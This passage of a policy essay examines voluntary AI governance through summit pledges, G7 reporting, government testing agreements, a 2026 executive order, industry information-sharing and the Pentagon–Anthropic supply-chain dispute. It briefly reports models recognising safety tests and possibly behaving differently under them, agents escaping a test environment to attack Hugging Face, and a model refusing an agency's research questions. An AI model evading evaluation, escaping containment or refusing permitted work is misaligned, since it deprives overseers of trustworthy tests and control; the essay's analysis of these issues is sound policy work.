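A legislature can bind companies without their consent, but it still needs their knowledge. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation in policymaking both inevitable and desirable. A law written without that participation might require tests only before a model's public release, and so would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal test.

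Governments can demand some of this knowledge. The FDA relies on evidence from manufacturers but makes the decision itself, and an AI regulator could do the same. It would still need staff who understood the evidence. In a policy brief for Mila, a Canadian AI institute, von Knebel notes that regulators struggle to hire specialists because companies pay more. Borrowing staff from companies would help but could give those companies influence over the regulator.

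Models may also behave differently during tests. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy. A dangerous model might therefore pass a compulsory test as easily as a voluntary one.

An American ban would also not stop Chinese companies from training models and publishing the weights. A government that controls access to a large market has some power over foreign companies. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that companies must comply with the AI Act to do business in Europe. But a developer can give up that market, and people there may still be able to download its models.

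A treaty could cover more developers, but each government would have to agree to join and might be able to leave later. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country withdraw on 90 days' notice, as North Korea did in 2003. A similar treaty for AI would bind companies in a member country without their consent, but only until that country's government withdrew.

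## What brings companies into governance and what they get in return

Until a law binds a developer, a government that wants its cooperation has to offer it something or threaten to take something away. The government can threaten legislation, among other things, or offer publicity, expert testing and contracts. Companies can also offer each other early warnings.

### Summit pledges

Governments have held four large AI summits: at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, in Seoul in 2024, in Paris in 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. A host government can ask companies to endorse a short text and then announce their names to the world's press. The company gets good publicity and meetings with ministers when it has only made a promise.

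*From Safety to Impact* (Ranjan, Bhandari and Bhatt, 2026) describes how the focus of the AI summits changed, starting with existential risks at Bletchley Park, adding voluntary commitments from companies in Seoul, and taking up sustainability and access to infrastructure in Paris.

The Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which have little to do with severe risks. Companies promised to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, so that researchers and officials can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised to test their models more thoroughly in underrepresented languages and cultures, as Nolan reported in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

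Neither commitment restricts which models a company may build or release. The stated aim of better language testing is to make models more reliable and accessible outside English-speaking markets. It could also make them safer, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developer tested less. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, said attendees had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but that these subjects "didn't make it to the official outcome". Stuart Russell was more positive and hoped the commitments would lead to binding international agreements.

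The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) lists eleven signatories in New Delhi: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, the Canadian company Cohere, and four Indian developers. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu are not on that list, though they signed in Seoul, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A company may be missing for reasons other than refusal. The New Delhi summit overlapped with Chinese New Year, and one participant called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent", according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*.

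Companies had strong commercial reasons to please the Indian government, which hosted the summit. Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru and said that India had become its second-largest market. OpenAI agreed to be the first customer of a new Indian data-centre business. A company with such plans gains from helping the government hold a successful summit, especially if the promises require little of the company. That doesn't mean India made any deal conditional on a signature.

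The usage data is due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, so it is too early to say which companies will comply. Outsiders will easily see whether a company has published any data, but the language promise will be harder to judge because adding even one language can count as "strengthening" its testing.

### Reporting to the G7

The New Delhi signatories are expected to report their progress through an older scheme, the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, started it in 2023 and agreed on a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. At the G7's request, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, created a form on which companies report how they apply the code. The OECD publishes the answers, which cover seven themes, including how a company identifies risks, secures its systems and handles incidents.

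Taking part costs little. The OECD's instructions, *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, estimate that the form takes three to four hours to complete. A large company will need longer if its lawyers and security staff review the answers, but an outside audit would cost far more.

The benefits are modest too. A company that commits to the code and completes the form can appear on an OECD list, and it has a document to show customers who ask how it manages risk. In *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Salesforce presented the scheme as a competitive advantage and a way to reduce the fragmentation of AI governance.

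According to Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025), the OECD checks that a company has answered every question and that its links work, but doesn't verify the substance of its answers. Careful and careless companies can therefore get the same listing.

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all reported in the first round, according to Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026). The OECD published 25 reports in 2025. It then simplified the form, and 31 organisations reported between June and September 2026, according to *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026). More organisations can still join, and the OECD's next analysis will include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027.

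By comparison, Brookings reports that 57 countries have joined a group that supports the process. Governments can support transparency more easily than companies can practise it, though many of those countries have few advanced developers of their own.

The rise from 25 to 31 doesn't show that coverage of frontier development has improved, because the OECD designed the new form partly to attract small firms and organisations that use AI without building it. One of the 2026 reports came from a micro-enterprise.

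The early reports were also hard to compare. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, found that they varied widely and attributed this partly to the form's loose structure. The new version combines tick-box answers with written descriptions, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and read how each one does it.

Russo and Choi (2026) used these answers to study AI agents in *Governing agentic AI*. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those report specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessments that cover the tools the model can use, the data it can see and the systems it can reach, as well as the model itself. An assessment of the model alone could miss the risk that agents escape their test environment, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests.

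The organisations reported all of this themselves. OpenAI took part in the first round, but readers of its 2025 report had no independent evidence of whether its controls would hold in July 2026.

### Testing agreements

A testing agreement requires much more of a company, because it must let government staff examine its model, often before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first such American agreements in 2024, with what is now CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also signed agreements by May 2026. Meta had not, although it signed the White House Accord four months later.

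In return, the company gets skilled testers and sometimes knowledge that it can't obtain on its own. For example, a developer may be unable to judge whether its model's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous, because the correct answer is classified, but officials with security clearances can check it. Testing can also find ordinary flaws. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day.

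Britain's AI Security Institute offers similar tests. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and published the results.

*Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) calls the American testing body a "bit player" in current debates and the British one far larger and more powerful. This difference probably affects what companies gain from joining. If testers find serious flaws that a developer's own staff missed, the developer has a reason to come back with its next model. A government can therefore make a voluntary agreement more attractive by hiring better testers, even without a new law. But better testers also find more reasons to delay a release, which may discourage companies in a hurry from taking part.

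CAISI's 40 or more assessments by May 2026 show that companies are supplying models, but not how many of those models the companies changed as a result. The testers have good reason to keep some findings private, because a detailed account of how to misuse a model would help people do it. They could still publish how many serious problems they found and how many the companies fixed before release.

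### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to create a more formal arrangement for models with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic's Mythos, which can find and exploit serious software flaws, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had raised fears about attacks on banks, power grids and other critical infrastructure. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, the order sets out this process:

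1. A developer submits a model to the government for evaluation.
2. Officials measure its cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
4. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
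5. The developer and the government can choose those partners together, so that the partners can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days therefore come before the first outside organisations receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Earlier drafts reportedly set the window at 90 days. The final figure was a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

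The difference between a 90-day and a 30-day window matters to a company with a short lead. If a developer expects a rival to match its model in 120 days, the longer window would use up three quarters of that lead and the shorter one only a quarter. The actual loss would be smaller if the company used the time for tests it would have run anyway.

The order does not authorise mandatory licensing, so a developer can legally release a model without submitting it. But according to Mondaq's analysis, participation may be hard to avoid in practice, because a company that declines risks damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny on national security grounds. That month's action over Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6 showed that officials had other ways to put pressure on developers.

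A company that joins gets a say in which organisations receive early access, but it gives up some control over that choice. The order contains no criteria for selecting the partners. Mondaq's analysis advises developers to find out who will see their models and how the government will protect model weights and trade secrets.

Trump also told the Treasury to set up a voluntary clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can share software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. Companies may hesitate to share what they find, because some of their protection from liability depends on a 2015 information-sharing law that has repeatedly lapsed.

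The order gives the main roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. They need only consult the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, so a company might have to deal with two sets of government testers.

Trump gave the agencies 60 days to design the framework. Shortly before the deadline, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that it was still unclear how the reviews would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary. On 3 August, an official confirmed that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration did not disclose the framework's text, its testing metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026,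 *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

As of 4 December, there was still no known public version and no known list of the companies that use it.

Officials can justify keeping the tests secret. If they published the questions, a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the government most. These risks don't explain why officials would also hide the rules on who qualifies, how long a review lasts and what happens when they find a problem. Without those rules, outsiders can't tell whether a company has complied. A developer that releases a model after giving the government ten days of access may have followed the framework exactly or ignored most of it.

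### The Frontier Model Forum

Companies can also organise themselves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum's *Our purpose* describes it as one way for companies to discuss and act on AI safety. The founders planned an advisory board and a charter, and offered to support government efforts such as the Hiroshima Process.

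In 2025, the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

Suppose a developer finds a series of questions that gets its model to explain how to make a nerve agent. The same trick may work on other companies' models, because developers train them in similar ways. If six members each find a different trick and share it, each can fix six problems after finding only one.

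A company that stays out can't free-ride as easily here as in the safety pacts described earlier, because it doesn't receive the warnings. But a member can receive warnings without sharing any. It may be reluctant to tell competitors about a weakness in its own product, particularly before it has a fix.

Outsiders can't tell how often members exchange warnings under the agreement. The Future of Life Institute found the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear.

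In November 2025, the institute found no sign that Meta had a framework for reporting serious incidents or had committed to notify a government when a model crossed a red line. A company can therefore agree to warn its competitors without promising to warn governments.

Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer belonged to the Forum when its members made the agreement, so their models may still have flaws that the members have fixed in their own.

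### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments buy AI as well as regulate it, and as large customers they can ask for safeguards as a condition of sale. The American government is similarly attaching conditions to research money to spread DNA screening. In 2026, however, the Pentagon used its buying power to seek fewer restrictions.

The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He issued the formal decision four days later, on 3 March.

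The Pentagon could have bought from another supplier. A designation goes further, because it lets the government prohibit contractors and subcontractors from using the company's products. A defence contractor that writes software with Claude may have to replace it or risk breaching its contract.

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the decisions in separate courts. In August, a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on one of the decisions. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found that the law did not allow the designation and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy.

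On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the reasoning. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had claimed that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. It also held that the law, unlike the one in the California case, did not require a bad motive on Anthropic's part, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

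The Pentagon has a serious argument, since soldiers can't depend on software that may stop working at a critical moment. But under this ruling, a company's safeguards can count as evidence that it is a security risk. The judges asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, not whether Anthropic's two limits were good policy, and they gave the government the benefit of the doubt because the case concerned national security.

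Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request in a filing on 20 October. They said Hegseth had decided first and found his reasons later, and that companies can't keep their safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation. On 18 November, the administration urged the full court not to rehear the case (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Unless Anthropic wins, contractors that rely on its models remain exposed.

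Anthropic went to court rather than drop its limits on military use, and other developers will take the case into account when they decide which limits to set. Suppose such a limit earns a company goodwill worth $100 million but carries a 10% chance of a designation that would cost it $2 billion. The expected loss is $200 million, twice the value of the goodwill, so a company that thinks only of money would drop the limit.

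The government also needs something from Anthropic. The former officials pointed out that the Pentagon is still interested in Anthropic's Mythos model but may struggle to use it while treating the company as a risk. A company can refuse more when its customers can't easily switch to another model.

Amodei signed the White House Accord four days after Anthropic lost its appeal. There is no evidence that the ruling influenced him, but a company in dispute with one part of the government has an extra reason to cooperate with another.

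### Do companies mainly join what they already do?

| Mechanism | Main incentive | What outsiders can verify | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit pledges | Publicity and goodwill from the host government | Who signed, and whether promised documents or data appear | Some embarrassment |
| G7 reporting | A public listing and a report to show customers | Whether a report exists and which practices it describes | Very low, since a company can skip the next report |
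| Testing agreements | Skilled testers and access to secret knowledge | That an agreement exists, and any findings that the testers or the company publish | Loss of that expertise, and possible suspicion |
| June 2026 order | Good relations with security officials and a say in who gets early access | Almost nothing while the framework is unpublished | Unknown, but possibly closer scrutiny |
| Frontier Model Forum | Warnings from competitors | Who belongs, but not what members share | Loss of the warnings |
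| Government purchasing | Revenue | What agencies disclose and what emerges in court | Lost sales, possibly including sales to contractors |

Outsiders mostly see the smallest contributions companies make to voluntary AI governance. Pledges and reports are public but require little of a company. Access to an unreleased model and frank warnings to competitors are worth far more, but companies usually provide them in private.

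Pledges and reports mostly seem to record what companies were doing already. Anthropic had been publishing data on how people use Claude since February 2025, and OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT use that September, so neither had to do much new to meet the first New Delhi promise. If eight of the eleven signatories already published such data, even full compliance would add only three publishers. Organisations can complete the G7 form by describing their practices without changing any of them. Some of those practices have other causes. Hersey noted that the first reports often cited EU legislation as an influence on how companies govern AI.

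The June order also partly follows existing practice. Anthropic had already given Mythos to about 50 organisations, and it expanded the group to about 200 on the day Trump signed the order. Under the order, the government may now help choose those partners and get the model before they do.

Testing agreements are the best evidence that a voluntary scheme can add to what companies do on their own. A developer can't give itself an independent examination or access to government secrets, and OpenAI repaired two vulnerabilities that outside testers had found. The Forum's agreement could also add something, since companies don't normally tell competitors about weaknesses in their products, but too little is public to know whether it does.

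Companies may accept these more demanding arrangements because they get something useful in return, while a pledge brings little beyond goodwill. Comparing participant numbers can't show whether this is true, because only a few companies have models that government testers want to examine, whereas almost any firm that uses AI can fill in the OECD's form.

A better test is whether a company does something new after joining that similar companies outside the scheme still don't do. For example, if a signatory of the New Delhi pledge that has never released usage data publishes some before the Geneva summit, the pledge will be a plausible cause. If only Anthropic, OpenAI and others that already publish such data do so, the pledge will probably have changed very little.

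## Whether companies that sign keep their promises

Two sets of company promises, made to the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, are old enough for outsiders to check. Some signatories did most of what they promised, and others did very little. Both sets also cover much internal work that outsiders can't see.

### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. All sixteen made essentially the same eight promises:

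1. Red-team their models, with their own staff and with outside experts, for dangers such as help with weapons and cyberattacks.
2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, including from their own employees.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks.
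6. Publish what their models can and can't do, along with the results of safety tests.
7. Study risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help the public understand the technology.

The text was three pages long and left many details undefined, such as how much red-teaming was enough. The White House created no system for monitoring the companies, and only the sixth promise required them to publish anything.

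The first version also applied only to models more powerful than any then available, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so a company with a weaker model could sign without promising anything about that model. For the September signatories, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's best existing model.

Vague promises are easy to keep. By July 2024, Google, Microsoft and Meta all had bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. But these bounties excluded jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, said such a bounty still "arguably complies with the commitment", according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*.

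The red-teaming promise was more specific. It mentioned a model's ability to copy itself, so Stein-Perlman could point out that Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test for this. Meta replied that it did test for autonomous hacking, which could be a first step towards a model copying itself.

### How sixteen companies scored

Wang and colleagues tried to measure compliance with the whole text. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the White House's wording, and answered each one for all sixteen companies. They relied only on what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and gave a company a point for each action its documents showed it had taken.

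One criterion was whether a company had reported its red-teaming results. The White House had asked companies to publish what these tests showed about a model's readiness for release. Amazon wrote that people inside and outside the company, as well as automated systems, had red-teamed its Nova models, but it didn't publish the results, so it got no point. Anthropic published results for Claude 3.5 and was one of only five companies, out of sixteen, to get the point.

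Two of the researchers separately scored every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the other 117 in discussion with their colleagues. Much of the disagreement came from the text's vague wording.

The average score was 53%, or 52% in the abstract that Wang and colleagues published in October 2025. OpenAI did best with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

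Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven scoring zero. The paper also gives an average of 23%, which credits Palantir with full marks instead of zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with governments, because both had agreed to let US government testers examine their models.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 also did better than those that signed in September, by 69% to 45%.

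These two patterns largely overlap, because six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average, so signing early doesn't seem to explain much by itself. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better, which agrees with what experts told the Boston Globe in 2023.

### Reading the scores

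The study measured what companies disclosed, and a company can do something without disclosing it, so a score of 53% doesn't mean that companies kept 53% of their promises. Publishing the details of a programme to catch disloyal employees, for example, might help those employees avoid it. A zero for weight security could therefore mean that a company had weak security or that it hadn't disclosed its measures. Still, for every question on weight security, at least one company published enough to earn the point, so some disclosure is possible.

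A zero for reporting red-teaming results is easier to interpret. The company had promised to publish something, and the researchers couldn't find it.

Some companies made promises that didn't apply to them. Eight of the sixteen didn't make models that produce images or sound, so they had nothing to watermark. Wang and colleagues gave these companies full marks on all four watermarking questions. Apple's total score was also four points. Without the watermarking points, Anthropic's score would fall from 80% to 77%, and companies with lower scores would lose more.

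The researchers were also generous to companies whose conduct was inconsistent. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody knows what the companies would have done without signing. All sixteen companies in the study were signatories, so the researchers couldn't compare them with companies that hadn't signed, and they didn't score the sixteen before July 2023. OpenAI, for example, might have earned most of its 25 points without signing.

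The scores also describe 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since signed testing agreements too, and bug bounties have improved at some companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits Meta with a bug bounty that covers catastrophic risks.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had exchanged warnings under their agreement, without naming the companies or the kinds of incident involved. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. Whether a company keeps its promise to share information with governments therefore still depends partly on what it decides at the time.

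Outsiders know little more about how companies secure their model weights than they did in 2024. The institute left spending on this security out of the index because companies rarely disclose it.

### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. The text, as the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces it, repeats most of the White House promises as "current best practices" and adds more demanding ones.

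Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. It would continue developing or releasing a model only if it judged the remaining risk to be below the threshold. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

The companies also agreed to publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The White House promises included no deadline for publishing a specific document.

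Many of the largest developers met it. On 8 February, METR's list of published policies included those of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42 (from the United Arab Emirates), Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, though xAI's was only a draft.

An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven companies, adding Cohere, the start-up Magic and the South Korean company Naver. Some of these may also have published their policies in time, since the February entry gave only examples. Nvidia, one of four companies that joined after Seoul, was added later and brought the total to twelve. The UK government added signatories to its official list only three days before the summit, so late joiners may have had less time to prepare.

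The twenty signatories stood as follows in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, based on the company list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* and METR's comparison of the documents.

| What the company had published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A framework with capability thresholds and conditions for halting both development and release | Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
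| A framework that lacks at least one of these | Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| A related document | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its own devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Sixty percent of the signatories had published a framework, but only 30% had published one with all three of the elements that matter most for stopping a dangerous model. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai), both original signatories. They were then 17 months late.

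The Seoul commitments may have done little to prompt the frameworks that appeared after the deadline, because European and Californian rules were by then giving companies other reasons to write them.

### What the companies published

A company can meet the deadline with a weak document. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories nine days after the Paris summit opened. It found that ten had not fulfilled every part of the promise, among them Meta and xAI, which had each published a document. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

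The group mainly complained that the thresholds were vague and left out some risks, even at companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft. These grades depend on the grader's standards, but METR, which did not grade the documents, also found large differences in their content.

Amazon's and xAI's frameworks, for example, have no conditions for halting development. Cohere's has none of the three elements in the table, though it includes safeguards for released models and their weights. The companies had promised frameworks "focused on severe risks", and most of the others concentrate on dangers such as biological weapons, but Cohere's deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory results and insecure code.

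A company can keep its promise without setting a capability threshold, because the Seoul text also lets it base thresholds on estimates of risk, on its safeguards or on how people will use the model. But it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and for many of the published thresholds it isn't.

The version of Anthropic's framework that METR compared had a threshold for models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices complete 30% of a laboratory procedure with a search engine and 45% with the model. One team of testers might call this significant help and tighten the safeguards, while another might call it a modest improvement and approve the release, and both could claim to have followed the framework.

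A numerical threshold, such as an improvement of ten percentage points, would remove the ambiguity, but it could be set at the wrong number, since nobody knows exactly how success in a test translates into danger outside it. Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds for this reason and argues that they allow flexibility while researchers' understanding of the risks is still developing. However, that flexibility means outsiders can't easily show that the company has broken its promise.

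The same problem affects the most important part of the Seoul text, the promise not to develop or release a model that is too dangerous. Since each company judges its own models, an outsider could prove a breach only if the company published evidence against itself. According to the Future of Life Institute, four of the leading developers have since weakened their promises to pause. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's framework, five of them from 2026, so anyone checking compliance first has to work out which version applied.

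The companies also promised to assign responsibility for carrying out the frameworks. The institute's reviewers found this part weak. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety group, and it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. xAI had no clear decision-maker.

The Seoul text set no deadline for putting a framework into practice, which takes longer than publishing one. Two years after Seoul, the institute recorded Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as "substantially implemented", on the basis of the companies' own answers. Work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI was still in progress. The reviewers rated Meta's framework below OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's, so Meta's progress doesn't mean that it was more careful than they were, since a company can finish sooner if it has promised less.

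### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then perhaps the most capable model in the world, free for anyone to use. It published no information about safety tests. Developers usually publish this in a *model card*, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and test results.

Nine days later, Google's head of product for Gemini said the release had no card because the company considered it "experimental", according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not answered when asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, said that Google had promised such reports to the Biden administration and later under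 the G7's code.

A short model card appeared about a month after the release. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter that called the release "a troubling breach of trust". PauseAI (2025), which organised the letter, based the charge on the Seoul commitments, especially the last of their eight paragraphs, in which companies promise to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models.

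Google DeepMind denied breaking its promises. It told Fortune that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside testers, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". But Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it in March.

The text gives each side some support. Google had promised to assess risks before deploying a model, and nobody has shown that it didn't. It had promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and the text doesn't require companies to show government testers a model before releasing it. The text also sets no deadline for a model card and leaves unclear whether an experimental release counts as deployment.

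The parliamentarians had a stronger case on the final paragraph. A company could comply with it by stating that no government had tested its model, but when Fortune asked Google whether one had, Google did not answer. The paragraph has no deadline, however, so Google could argue that it complied when it answered in August. By then the public had been using the model for five months, and the information was much less useful than it would have been in March.

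The Seoul text doesn't name a body to hear complaints, so nobody had the authority to settle the matter. In July, a member of Parliament asked the British government for its assessment of Google's compliance. The minister Feryal Clark answered that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the AI Security Institute was discussing safety frameworks with all the major developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025).

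Des Browne, a former defence secretary who signed the letter, warned of a dangerous race if leading companies treated such commitments as optional. The letter asked Google for a specific timetable for publishing safety reports on future models. A timetable would have fixed the main defect in the promise, which was the lack of a clear deadline. If the report had been due on the day of release, it would have been late on 26 March.

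### Grades in 2026

The *AI Safety Index*, which the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026, is a broader and more recent assessment. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to the protection of whistleblowers. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades, counting an A+ as 4.3 points and an F as zero.

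| Company | Overall score | Grade for safety framework | Seoul promise to publish a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | Published |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Published |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Published |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | Published |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Signed but did not publish |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | Did not sign |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | Published |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | Did not sign |
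| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Signed but did not publish |

Anthropic has the highest score, a C+. The two companies that signed in Seoul and published nothing average 0.61, slightly less than the 0.67 of the two that never signed. With only four companies, the difference means little, but there is no sign that signing alone goes with better practice. The scoring also favours signatories, because the Seoul commitments are one of the 37 indicators.

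xAI's position suggests that publishing a framework isn't enough either. It met the most visible part of its promise, yet it ranks below two companies without a framework. Reviewers found no procedure at xAI that connects a breach of its thresholds to a decision about releasing a model.

The index also found that almost no company had arranged a fully independent review of its safety tests, and that some evaluators received money from the company whose model they examined. Only OpenAI disclosed the timing of its outside testing relative to its internal use of a model. It said the testing finished only after employees had been using the model widely for some time.

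A company can get a low grade without breaking a promise, because the experts applied their own standards and some indicators concern things that companies never promised, such as endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence. The experts could also weigh the indicators within each area as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Like Wang and colleagues, they depended mostly on public information and couldn't verify what companies reported.

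Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risks and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers of open-weight models, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. This reasonably defends some low marks, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

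Public grades may put pressure on companies. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that few companies had been interested in taking part at first, but that the questionnaire was already influencing their internal discussions. But he has an interest in saying so, and xAI, which had answered the previous questionnaires, did not answer this one.

### Which promises companies keep

Wang and colleagues recommend that governments ask for precise promises, tailor them to each company and make the results public. The Seoul commitments suggest that governments should also set a deadline. All four ideas are sensible, but the evidence for each differs.

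A company that breaks a precise promise is easier to catch. Stein-Perlman could criticise the lack of tests for self-replication because the White House text mentioned them. There is less evidence that precision makes companies comply. The promise to have a programme for detecting insider threats was one of the most specific in the White House text, and almost no company showed that it had one. The promise to protect children was one of the vaguest, and eleven of the sixteen companies earned the point for it. Companies score well on vague promises partly because so many actions satisfy them.

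The case for deadlines is stronger. METR's first comparison of companies' policies, in August 2024, covered three. Two days before the Paris summit, at least eight companies had published a policy, if xAI's draft counts. Companies that missed the summit deadline faced no new one, and few of them published a policy afterwards. This pattern is consistent with the summit having made willing companies hurry. But some of them may have been preparing a policy anyway, and approaching European regulation gave them another reason to do so.

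Outsiders can't confirm that a company kept a promise without public evidence, but requiring companies to publish doesn't guarantee that they will. Under the same White House commitment, companies promised to report both their models' capabilities and their safety evaluations. All sixteen reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations. The same researchers scored both promises in the same way, so differences in method can't explain the gap. A more likely reason is that a list of capabilities helps sell a model, while safety test results can embarrass the company.

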